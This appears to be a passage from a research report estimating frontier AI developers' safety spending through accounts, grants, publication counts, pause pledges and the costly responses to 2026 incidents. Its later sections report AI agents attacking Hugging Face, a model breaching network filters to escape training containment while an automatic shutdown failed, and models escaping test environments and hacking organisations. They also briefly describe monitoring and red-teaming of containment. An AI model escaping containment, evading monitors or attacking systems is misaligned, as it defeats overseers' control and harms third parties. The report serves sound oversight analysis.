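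Anthropic also has a commercial reason to seek trust. Customers paying at least $100,000 a year supplied 74 per cent of its revenue in the year to September 2026, and such businesses care about reliability. Sacra describes trust as one way Anthropic sets itself apart from OpenAI, but the example it gives is a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep Claude free of advertisements. Anthropic may be able to earn this kind of trust by spending on privacy, security and dependable models, without funding research on severe risks.

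Safety measures can also reduce a company's sales, and accounts don't record lost sales as an expense. The 5 to 7 per cent of revenue that Anthropic traced to rule-breaking customers was worth $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the company had removed all those customers at the start, its accounts would have shown lower revenue and no corresponding safety cost. The same is true when stronger safeguards limit or delay a release, a risk that Sacra also draws from the prospectus.

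In its first amendment, on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach its safety framework's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development. By 10 November it had concluded that it met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company was considering human approval for some research tasks that its models now carry out automatically. Such a rule could slow research considerably, but the accounts would show only the reviewers' pay, and would not separate it from other staff pay.

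The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, after a close reading of the filing, that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow frontier development unless the whole industry did. But a prospectus is a poor guide to a company's priorities. It is meant to sell shares, and executives who expect to spend heavily on safety have reason not to emphasize it to investors.

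### Other developers' accounts

SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, went public in June 2026 and raised $86.2 billion. Its accounts combine an AI developer with a rocket and satellite business, so its total R&D spending is a poor measure of its spending on AI research. The four safety staff that xAI reported in 2025 would cost about $5 million a year at Anthropic's average cost per person, which is far too little to notice in the accounts of a company that size. Revenue is no better as a denominator. Deutscher reported that SpaceX also has a contract worth more than $100 billion to supply Anthropic with computing power, so its AI revenue could rise sharply because a rival's models were selling well.

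Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, reported R&D spending of $39.5 billion in 2022 and $49.3 billion in 2024, about 14 per cent of revenue in both years. R&D spending thus grew roughly in proportion to revenue (an elasticity of about 1), whereas at Anthropic its share of revenue fell steeply. But Alphabet's total includes work on search, phones and self-driving cars. *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a page on an AI-risk reference site, estimates DeepMind's 2025 budget at $8 billion to $12 billion and says safety research there has no separate budget line.

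The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so a safety budget of 1 per cent of costs would have been $340 million, or 2.6 per cent of revenue. Nearly half of its costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Outsiders cannot tell from these payments whether the chips were used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run alignment experiments.

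OpenAI's early tax returns also don't show how much it spent on safety. It began as a nonprofit, and US nonprofits must divide their spending between charitable programmes, management and fundraising. Since AI research was the charitable programme, work to make models more capable and work to make them safer were counted together. OpenAI reported spending about $11 million in 2016, including more than $7 million on pay. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses.

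### Grants to outside researchers

Grants are easier to measure because developers usually announce the amount. In December 2023, OpenAI launched a $10 million programme for outside research on superalignment, which its new internal team was also working on. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was a partner in the programme, so OpenAI may have contributed less than $10 million. In 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research led by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

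| Money announced | Amount | Revenue in the same period | Amount relative to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's superalignment grants, 2023 | $10 million, with a partner | $1 billion run rate | up to 1% |
| OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, 2026 | $7.5 million | over $40 billion run rate | under 0.02% |
| OpenAI Foundation's commitment, 2025 | $25 billion, for all purposes | $13.07 billion | 191% |
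| Anthropic's donation matching, third quarter of 2026 | $2.0 billion, for all purposes | $17.0 billion | 12% |

Relative to revenue, OpenAI's 2026 grant was about a fiftieth the size of the 2023 programme. This comparison uses only two announcements, which are not a complete record of OpenAI's giving, and it overstates the decline if OpenAI made other grants in 2026. But OpenAI would have had to give about $400 million that year to match the 2023 ratio. Internal safety spending may not have declined in the same way, since a company that can afford to hire more safety researchers has less need to fund outsiders.

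In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. The donors included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. Google's contribution also covered Google DeepMind, but the size of that contribution is not known. Even if Google had paid the whole $10 million, this would have been about 0.003 per cent of Alphabet's 2023 revenue. The same payment would have been almost a quarter of Anthropic's revenue that year, which was $41 million.

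An announcement also doesn't show when researchers receive the money. A grant programme may choose recipients months later and pay them in instalments over several years. Comparing payments with revenue requires the amount each developer transferred each year, which none of the totals above provides.

The difference matters most for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and curing diseases, and to AI resilience. AI resilience means helping society withstand the risks of AI, which is much broader than alignment research. The foundation did not set a timetable or say how it would divide the money between the two areas. If, hypothetically, it spent half on resilience over ten years, it would spend $1.25 billion a year, about 3 per cent of OpenAI's run rate in August 2026.

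The foundation's money comes mainly from its stake in OpenAI, which *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* puts at 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion. The foundation can therefore give more as OpenAI's value rises, even if the company's own safety budget stays the same. The page also mentions pledges by Anthropic's founders to give away much of their stock. Those gifts could eventually be far larger than any grant in the table, but they would be personal donations, so they would not raise Anthropic's safety share.

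Anthropic's $2.0 billion charge is different because it has already appeared in the accounts. Nolan reported that the charge was non-cash and relates to a programme matching employees' donations. Some of the donations may support AI safety organisations, but no breakdown is known. The charge raised Anthropic's operating costs for the quarter by about 13 per cent, so a safety team with an unchanged budget would have appeared to receive a smaller share of those costs.

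### The estimate of 1 to 8 per cent

A commonly repeated range puts developers' safety spending at 1 to 8 per cent of their budgets. It combines three estimates from the page *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*: 1 to 3 per cent for OpenAI, 3 to 5 per cent for Google DeepMind and 5 to 8 per cent for Anthropic. The page cites no earlier source for them. A footnote calls Anthropic's figure an author estimate based on the company's public statements about the size and focus of its safety team. The page also notes that its cost figures rest partly on inference and that developers may define safety spending differently.

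Newer accounts lower the percentage for OpenAI and raise it for Anthropic. The page assumed that OpenAI spent $200 million to $400 million on safety out of roughly $14 billion in 2025. The same amount would be 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of the reported costs of $34 billion. For Anthropic, the page divided $400 million to $700 million by a revenue run rate of $9 billion, which gave 4.4 to 7.8 per cent. The company's actual 2025 revenue was about half that, so the same spending would have been 9 to 15 per cent of revenue.

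Staff and compute figures allow a rough check of this page's range for OpenAI. If OpenAI had 200 safety staff who cost as much as Anthropic's average employee, and safety received the 1 to 2 per cent of compute reported for the Superalignment team, safety spending for 2025 would be $400 million to $570 million, or 1.2 to 1.7 per cent of costs. This falls within the range, but the estimate uses Anthropic's pay and the compute share of a team that OpenAI has disbanded.

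Anthropic's estimate is harder to support. The 40 technical safety researchers in the September 2025 count would have cost about $50 million at $1.2 million each. To reach even $400 million, Anthropic would have needed to spend another $350 million on other safety staff, safeguards or compute. If all of that had gone to compute for narrow safety research, it would have been nearly 9 per cent of the company's research compute. Anthropic may have spent that much, particularly if the estimate includes security and content moderation, but no published figure confirms it.

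## Safety research as a share of publications

Publications are one of the few kinds of safety output that outsiders can count year by year at several frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute lists almost three times as many safety publications for Anthropic in 2025 as in 2023. Over the same period, Anthropic's revenue grew more than a hundredfold, and the safety share of its research posts seems to have shrunk. At OpenAI that share seems to have grown. Neither trend is good evidence about spending, because developers keep most of their capabilities research secret and have changed what they are willing to publish.

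### How a paper count can mislead

A count gives every paper the same weight, but some papers cost far more than others. At Anthropic's average staff cost of about $1.2 million per person per year, a paper that takes one researcher a month costs $100,000 in staff time. A paper that takes ten people a year costs $12 million, or 120 times as much, excluding the cost of chips. If a safety team switched from small papers to large experiments, it would publish fewer papers even as its budget grew.

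Developers' researchers also write many papers with people at universities, so a developer's count depends on how credit for joint papers is assigned. Of the safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, 107 had an author from Google DeepMind, but DeepMind led only 42. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) divides the credit by author, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four would count as half a paper for OpenAI.

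Some safety work never becomes a paper. Writing papers takes time, which deters safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Teams that run safeguards seem to publish even less. Strauss and colleagues collected more than 9,000 papers on generative AI from five companies and six US universities, and only four dealt with moderation and filtering. Publication counts therefore mostly measure narrow safety work, and a developer could greatly expand its safeguards without publishing more papers.

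### Research posts at three companies

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure safety's share of what developers publish. It used a program to collect the title and date of every publication on the research blogs of OpenAI and Anthropic and in Google DeepMind's index of papers. The resulting dataset contains 59 posts from OpenAI since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021, and 233 papers from DeepMind, whose index starts in 2023.

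One of Google's Gemini language models read each title and estimated the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve made of straight segments for each company to estimate how likely a publication was to be about safety at any given time.

Safety research's share of publications fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. The author, who thinks developers should devote a very high share of their research to safety, called Anthropic's decline "very robust" and the biggest surprise in the data. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

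But the author doubted that the curves measure effort. Anthropic's research may have kept the same balance while the teams building products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, started to publish more. OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for a blog post than Anthropic does, and an entry in DeepMind's index is less significant than a post on a company's front page. The author thought the study's biggest fault was counting all of these equally, and suggested using preprints instead.

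The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying two posts from a typical year would change that year's safety share by 33 percentage points. The 90 per cent confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly do, so there is little support for ranking them.

Anthropic's decline may be partly a data error. The program seems to have missed the company's separate alignment blog, and a reader listed 15 posts that appear only there. For example, if Anthropic's main research page had 30 posts in a year, 12 of them about safety, the safety share would be 40 per cent. Adding 15 safety posts from the alignment blog would raise it to 60 per cent. If Anthropic has published more of its safety work on that blog over time, the share on the main page would have fallen even if the research had not changed.

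DeepMind publishes a lot of science, such as its work on protein structure, that has little counterpart at OpenAI or Anthropic. Those papers lower the safety share of its publications without reducing its safety research on Gemini models.

### Safety publications by year

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index gives the number of safety publications, not their share of all publications. It builds on a collection compiled by Zach Stein-Perlman, who evaluates developers through his project AI Lab Watch. The collection roughly covers narrow safety work. It leaves out capabilities research, papers on hallucinations (false statements by models) and model cards (the documents developers publish about each new model).

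| Safety publications | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | 2026 at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 19 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 12 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 17 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The institute found four publications from Alibaba and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

Stein-Perlman compiled the data up to July 2025 and the institute's staff added everything after that, so the 2025 column combines their work. A change in 2026 could appear just because the staff searched harder or applied the rules differently. Stein-Perlman had called his choices about what to include somewhat inconsistent, and he mostly ignored collaborations with outside researchers.

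These counts are also low enough for chance to matter. DeepMind published seven papers in five months in early 2026, an annual pace nearly double its 2025 total. But if papers appear at random around a steady average, that count is compatible with an average of anywhere from about 7 to 35 a year.

Anthropic's safety share could have fallen even though its safety publications rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025. If its other research posts had grown from 3 to 30 over the same period, the share would have fallen from 70 to 40 per cent. OpenAI's safety publications fell from 12 in 2024 to 9 in 2025, but if its other posts had dropped from 12 to 3, its safety share would have risen from 50 to 75 per cent.

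Safety publication counts grew slowly compared with revenue. Anthropic's safety publications rose 2.9-fold between 2023 and 2025, while its revenue rose from $41 million to about $4.6 billion. The elasticity of publications with respect to revenue was therefore 0.22. In early 2026 the company published safety work at about the same pace as in 2025, although its first-half revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier.

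OpenAI's count of safety publications rose 4.5-fold between 2023 and 2025 while its revenue run rate rose 13-fold, which gives an elasticity of 0.59. That figure is very sensitive to the 2023 count, which was only two. If Stein-Perlman had overlooked two more publications from that year, the elasticity would be 0.32. From 2023 to 2024, the count rose sixfold and the run rate fivefold, the only case in which safety publications outgrew revenue. The count then fell while the run rate more than doubled.

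A fairer measure is the number of safety publications per technical employee. The data company Zeki estimated that research and engineering staff grew by an average of 152 per cent a year at Anthropic, 97 per cent at OpenAI and 27 per cent at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). If those averages held from 2023 to 2025, technical staff grew 6.4-fold at Anthropic, 3.9-fold at OpenAI and 1.6-fold at DeepMind. On that basis, safety publications per head rose slightly at OpenAI and fell by more than half at Anthropic. They also fell by more than half at DeepMind, where the number of safety publications dropped by nearly a third.

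That comparison does not show whether papers on other subjects fell by as much per head. New technical staff at a company with a popular product may spend their time on engineering and publish nothing, whether or not they work on safety.

### What the companies' safety papers cover

An earlier study shows how much of this research is also commercially useful. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams searched the companies' websites, searched a preprint server for titles with certain keywords, and then assigned each paper to a category.

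The largest category, with 31 papers, was better use of human feedback in training. Another 19 papers were on interpretability, 10 on making models behave reliably in unusual situations and 9 on tests for dangerous capabilities. One paper was on creating misaligned models for study, and none were on controlling models that might be misaligned or on the risks of interactions between AI systems.

Training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful. Without that category, the total would fall from 80 to 49.

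Their search also missed papers. A reader who knew the field estimated that it had missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability research, because those papers lacked the right keywords in their titles and weren't on the company's website. An error that large exceeds most of the yearly changes in the institute's table.

Strauss and colleagues used keywords and then a language model to identify papers on safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025. When they divided credit for each paper among its authors, these papers made up 16 per cent of the companies' generative AI research and 12 per cent of the universities'. They left out research unrelated to generative AI, so DeepMind's other research distorts their figures less.

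Safety's 16 per cent share of publications is far above its 3.4 per cent share of staff in Olson's count of four developers, but the two figures measure different things. Strauss and colleagues included research on performance tests, privacy and bias as well as narrow safety work. Google DeepMind also wrote 63 per cent of the companies' papers, compared with 4 per cent each for OpenAI and Anthropic, so the average is weak evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers whose revenue has grown fastest. If safety papers are easier to publish than capabilities papers, safety's share of publications will exceed its share of staff under any definition.

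### Safety's share of all AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles related to AI safety published between 2018 and 2023. Annual output grew by 312 per cent, but safety made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research. The count used a very broad definition of AI safety and relied on a machine-learning model that sometimes picked out the wrong articles.

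An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, also reported 2 per cent, for 2017 to 2022. This is weak evidence that the share stayed constant, because the two periods overlap in five of their six years and even a clear change at either end would hardly affect the rounded figure.

Safety research on advanced AI or misalignment grew from 0.3 per cent of papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only two of the three. These shares come from a language model that used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers the conferences accepted over this period, and labelled 2,328 as safety research.

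Most of that growth came from outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety group, developer or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. Academic interest in safety can therefore grow quickly while developers' safety share stays flat or falls. The conference figures leave out blog posts and unsubmitted preprints, where much of the developers' safety work appears.

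### Tighter rules on publishing

By January 2026, AI companies were withholding research they might once have shared, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. Withholding research can raise safety's share of publications without any new safety work, because the research that most helps rivals is usually about capabilities.

Suppose a company completes 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects every year. At first it publishes 8 of the safety projects and 45 of the capabilities projects, so safety makes up 15 per cent of its publications. It then tightens its publication rules and publishes only 6 safety projects and 9 capabilities projects. The safety share rises to 40 per cent, although the company does the same research as before and publishes less of its safety work.

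DeepMind's publication rules are the best documented. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. The changes made it harder to publish valuable techniques and work that could expose weaknesses in products, which would include some safety research. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also relays accounts from safety researchers at DeepMind that it was harder to get resources or permission to publish.

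Unlike a ban, a six-month embargo lowers the yearly count of papers only until the first delayed papers come out. DeepMind's count of safety papers dipped in 2025 and picked up in early 2026, as it would after an embargo, but chance or the change in who compiled the counts could also explain this.

Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Secrecy may not explain all of that decline. Publications also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no comparable reason to hide results, so the database may have been slow to add recent papers.

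Companies also have reasons to withhold safety research. Delaney and colleagues point out that some of it makes models more capable, which would help competitors, and that a detailed account of a safeguard can help people defeat it. Reputation may be another reason. According to Gizmodo's summary of a *Wired* report, OpenAI has become "more guarded" about publishing its economists' negative findings, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace, and at least two employees left because of conflict over this. Those findings are economic research rather than narrow safety work, but a paper showing that a model deceives its users could embarrass the company just as much.

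Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, also sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish about their models. A developer could therefore pay for more outside testing, and little of it might appear in the public record.

Much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in the 60-page system cards that accompany its new models, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Most counts, including those by the Future of Life Institute and by Strauss and colleagues, exclude such documents. The drop in OpenAI's count from 12 to 9 could therefore mean that its researchers reported more of their results in system cards and fewer in papers.

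## Promises, delayed releases and legal duties

When a developer postpones a model or stops a training run for safety reasons, it gives up something of value, and that sacrifice is evidence of how much safety is worth to it. Until 2026 the public record consisted mostly of promises, few of which specified an amount, and by July of that year four leading developers had weakened their promises to pause. OpenAI then halted important training twice, in August and September, both times after its models had got past the limits set for them.

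### The record of promises

Apart from OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of its compute, none of the main promises fixed an amount of money, staff or time.

| Promise | Made | Amount fixed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments: test models, protect their weights, empower trust and safety teams | July 2023 | No | Mixed, and often untestable |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities | September 2023 | No | Weakened |
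| OpenAI: release no model until safeguards bring its risk down to a set level | December 2023 | No | Weakened |
| Google DeepMind: pause if a model nears a danger threshold without adequate safeguards | May 2024 | No | Weakened |
| Seoul commitments: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | May 2024 | No | Kept by five developers, broken by Z.ai and Mistral |
| Seoul commitments: assign "sufficient resources" to safety | May 2024 | No | Untestable |
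| Meta: stop developing a model that poses a critical risk | February 2025 | No | Weakened |
| OpenAI: halt development at its "Critical" risk level until it has specified safeguards | April 2025 | No | Disputed |
| OpenAI: give outside evaluators "employee level" access | September 2026 | No | Partly kept so far |

The Seoul commitments came out of an international AI summit in May 2024. Signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks. Z.ai and Mistral signed too, but the Future of Life Institute found no framework from either by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

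Some companies kept this promise at little extra cost. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists its Preparedness Framework as progress on the summit commitments, but the company had published that framework in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit.

The White House commitments have been checked the most systematically. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the 16 signatories' public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

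One indicator comes close to measuring resources. To pass it, a company had to name a trust and safety team and show that the team had either adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, passed. Both did so because of their teams' authority, such as assessing products before launch, and not because they disclosed a budget. OpenAI failed this indicator despite its high total score.

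A company could fail an indicator without breaking a promise, because the signatories had not promised to publish most of this information. They also had reason to withhold some of it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, where a detailed account of the defences could help someone steal the weights. Vague wording was also hard to judge, and the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores.

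The scores have no obvious connection with revenue. Apple and Nvidia earned far more than Anthropic in 2024 and scored much lower. The high scorers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Forum members build frontier models and had already written policies for them, so they had more documents to show.

### Why the pause promises weakened

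A promise to pause could cost a developer more to keep than any of its other promises, because a long pause delays every product that depends on the next model. Anthropic's original framework committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, version 3.0 of the framework only commits the company to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated from its own.

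OpenAI added a similar condition in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, although it says it would remain more protective than the rival.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Those views are a reason for caution about the reviewers' verdict that Anthropic's retreat "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but they matter less for the changes themselves, since anyone can compare the old and new texts.

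The companies' main justification is that a lab that pauses alone can lose ground to its rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made this argument. The race models partly support it. If three developers each contribute a third of the danger, a pause by one removes at most a third of it, and less if its customers and researchers move to the other two. The company that pauses also bears all the resulting losses.

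This reasoning is more convincing for a long pause than for a short one. A developer three months ahead of its rivals can stop for two weeks and still be ahead. A company worried about falling behind could therefore have promised a limited pause, say a month, instead of making the whole promise depend on its competitors. The institute's reviewers warned of a collective race to the bottom because no one pauses if every developer waits for the others.

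In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But according to the institute, these offers would take effect only if several well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms that each could verify. None of the proposals defined what would start or end a pause. OpenAI later proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds, but it did not specify the first threshold.

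Coordination also carries a legal risk, because competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to produce less. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Altman's support for a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by late September.

OpenAI's promise about its Critical risk level is the only one in the table that a dangerous model has clearly tested. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard (Fortune, 2026). In July, safety experts told the magazine that the company might already have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the company's Astra model had reached that level for hacking. The company had paused much of its work on Astra, but let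 some training and evaluation continue under stricter security. Whether that kept the promise depends on the meaning of "specified". Under a literal reading, OpenAI could resume development as soon as it had written down what the safeguards should be, even if it had not finished building them.

### Time spent on testing

Testing takes time as well as money. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from several months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023. For o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, some had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

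OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could well explain part of the cut. A program can test a model on thousands of questions about pathogens overnight, which would take human testers weeks. Automation helps less in discovering a danger that nobody has thought to write questions about, and the tester's remark about GPT-4 was about such a discovery.

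As a developer's revenue grows, each week that testing delays a release costs it more. OpenAI's sales came to about $19 million a week at its 2023 run rate and about $770 million at its August 2026 run rate. Customers keep paying for existing models during a delay, so the developer loses only the extra sales the new model would have brought in. If a new model would add 5 per cent to sales, holding it back for a week would have cost about $1 million in 2023 and $38 million in 2026. A developer that kept its testing time constant would therefore lose more sales as it grew, and would have to test faster every year to keep that loss from rising.

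No later series of testing times has appeared for OpenAI or any other developer. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to its own staff's use of models, and it said that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. That order was riskier in 2026 than in 2023, because several of the 2026 incidents happened inside the companies, before release.

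### The costly acts of 2026

| Act | What prompted it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model | Its own assessment of the model's abilities | Lost sales; no figure |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, August | An attack by its agents, and evidence about Astra | $20 million to $1 billion of compute |
| OpenAI expands monitoring, August | The same | About a fifth of the inference it monitors |
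| OpenAI pauses work on its top models, September | A model's escape on 20 September | Up to $750 million of compute |
| OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Safety concerns before release | Lost sales; no figure |
| Anthropic moves about 150 engineers to safety and reliability (unconfirmed) | Break-ins by its models during tests | About $180 million a year |
| Both companies admit outside evaluators, autumn | A pledge by Anthropic, which OpenAI then matched | A few million dollars |

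The first pause came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold with no end date. The company wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not publish a figure.

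The cost of the compute wasted during the two-week pause is uncertain. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that went to research, as in 2025, two weeks of research compute cost about $960 million. This is the upper limit on the waste, assuming every research chip stood idle. But OpenAI moved many chips to other work, and total use fell by only about 2 per cent after the August restrictions on Astra. If idle time during the pause was similar, the waste came to about $19 million.

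The delay may have cost OpenAI revenue as well as leaving chips idle. The company's revenue run rate roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, or about 4 per cent growth every two weeks. A company that fell two weeks behind that path and never caught up would lose about $1.7 billion in annual revenue. The real loss was probably much smaller, because OpenAI kept selling its existing products and not all of its growth depends on new models.

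The new monitoring will outlast either pause. Simple detectors check every step of a model's output and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored, and it will not bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the system covered a tenth of OpenAI's planned compute spending, or $5 billion a year, it would cost $1 billion, or 2 per cent of the total. That alone would match the upper end of what the Superalignment team reportedly received. The cost also rises automatically as OpenAI trains more, unless engineers make the monitors cheaper, as Anthropic did with its classifiers.

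The second pause began after a model escaped from a training environment on 20 September. The model was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and contacted a public chatbot. TechSpot reported that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

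OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a written argument that the set-up was safe. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI said the incident had "exposed a gap in our controls", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped the run, and then all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Eleven days of research compute would have cost about $750 million, which is again an upper limit.

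The repairs also used compute. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using a large amount of compute to have the company's strongest models attack the new barriers. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet.

On 28 September OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. This delay was closer to a planned safeguard than either pause was, because a check before release worked as intended. But it came eight days after the escape and one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so public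 pressure may have influenced the decision.

In September OpenAI presented its August pause as proof that it keeps a broader commitment to slow or stop whenever it finds a safety risk unacceptable. It stopped without waiting for its rivals, which counts against the view that competition makes it impossible for one company to pause alone. But OpenAI alone decides which risks are unacceptable, so if it carried on, an outsider could not show that it had broken the commitment.

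If costly measures mostly follow incidents, the safety share will jump after a scare rather than rise smoothly with revenue, and it may fall back as the company grows and memories fade. In the small model, an incident raises the firm's estimate of the danger, k, so the firm spends more on safety at any level of revenue. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of the revenue elasticity of safety spending than their size suggests.

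### Restricted releases and reassigned staff

Anthropic's main sacrifice of 2026 was to restrict the release of its Mythos model before any known disaster. Mythos could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run, and it found thousands of them across almost every major operating system and browser. The company judged the model too dangerous for unrestricted release and did not give the public a version with safeguards, Fable 5, until June. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended under export-control rules. Only the first restriction is evidence of Anthropic's priorities, because the government imposed the second.

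The sales Anthropic gave up are hard to estimate. It was short of compute, so it could have used the chips that did not serve Mythos for paying customers of its other models. If it did, the restriction cost less than the demand for Mythos would suggest. Selling first to chosen partners has also become common. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both Anthropic and OpenAI were doing it.

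Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's August pause, arguing that its safety guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that would make such a pause necessary. But that summer its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked three organisations, which weakens the argument. A misconfigured network had let them out, so the failure lay partly in the testing arrangements, but developers can also spend money on containment.

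北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams and pausing non-essential training. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed the figure. If it is right, Anthropic moved 2.8 per cent of its 5,300 employees, a share almost as large as the one Olson estimates for all safety staff at four developers. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, 150 people cost about $180 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of the company's operating costs at their third-quarter pace. The transfer would raise safety's share of staff far more than its share of spending. Both increases would be temporary if the engineers went back to product work after a few months.

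### Outside evaluators

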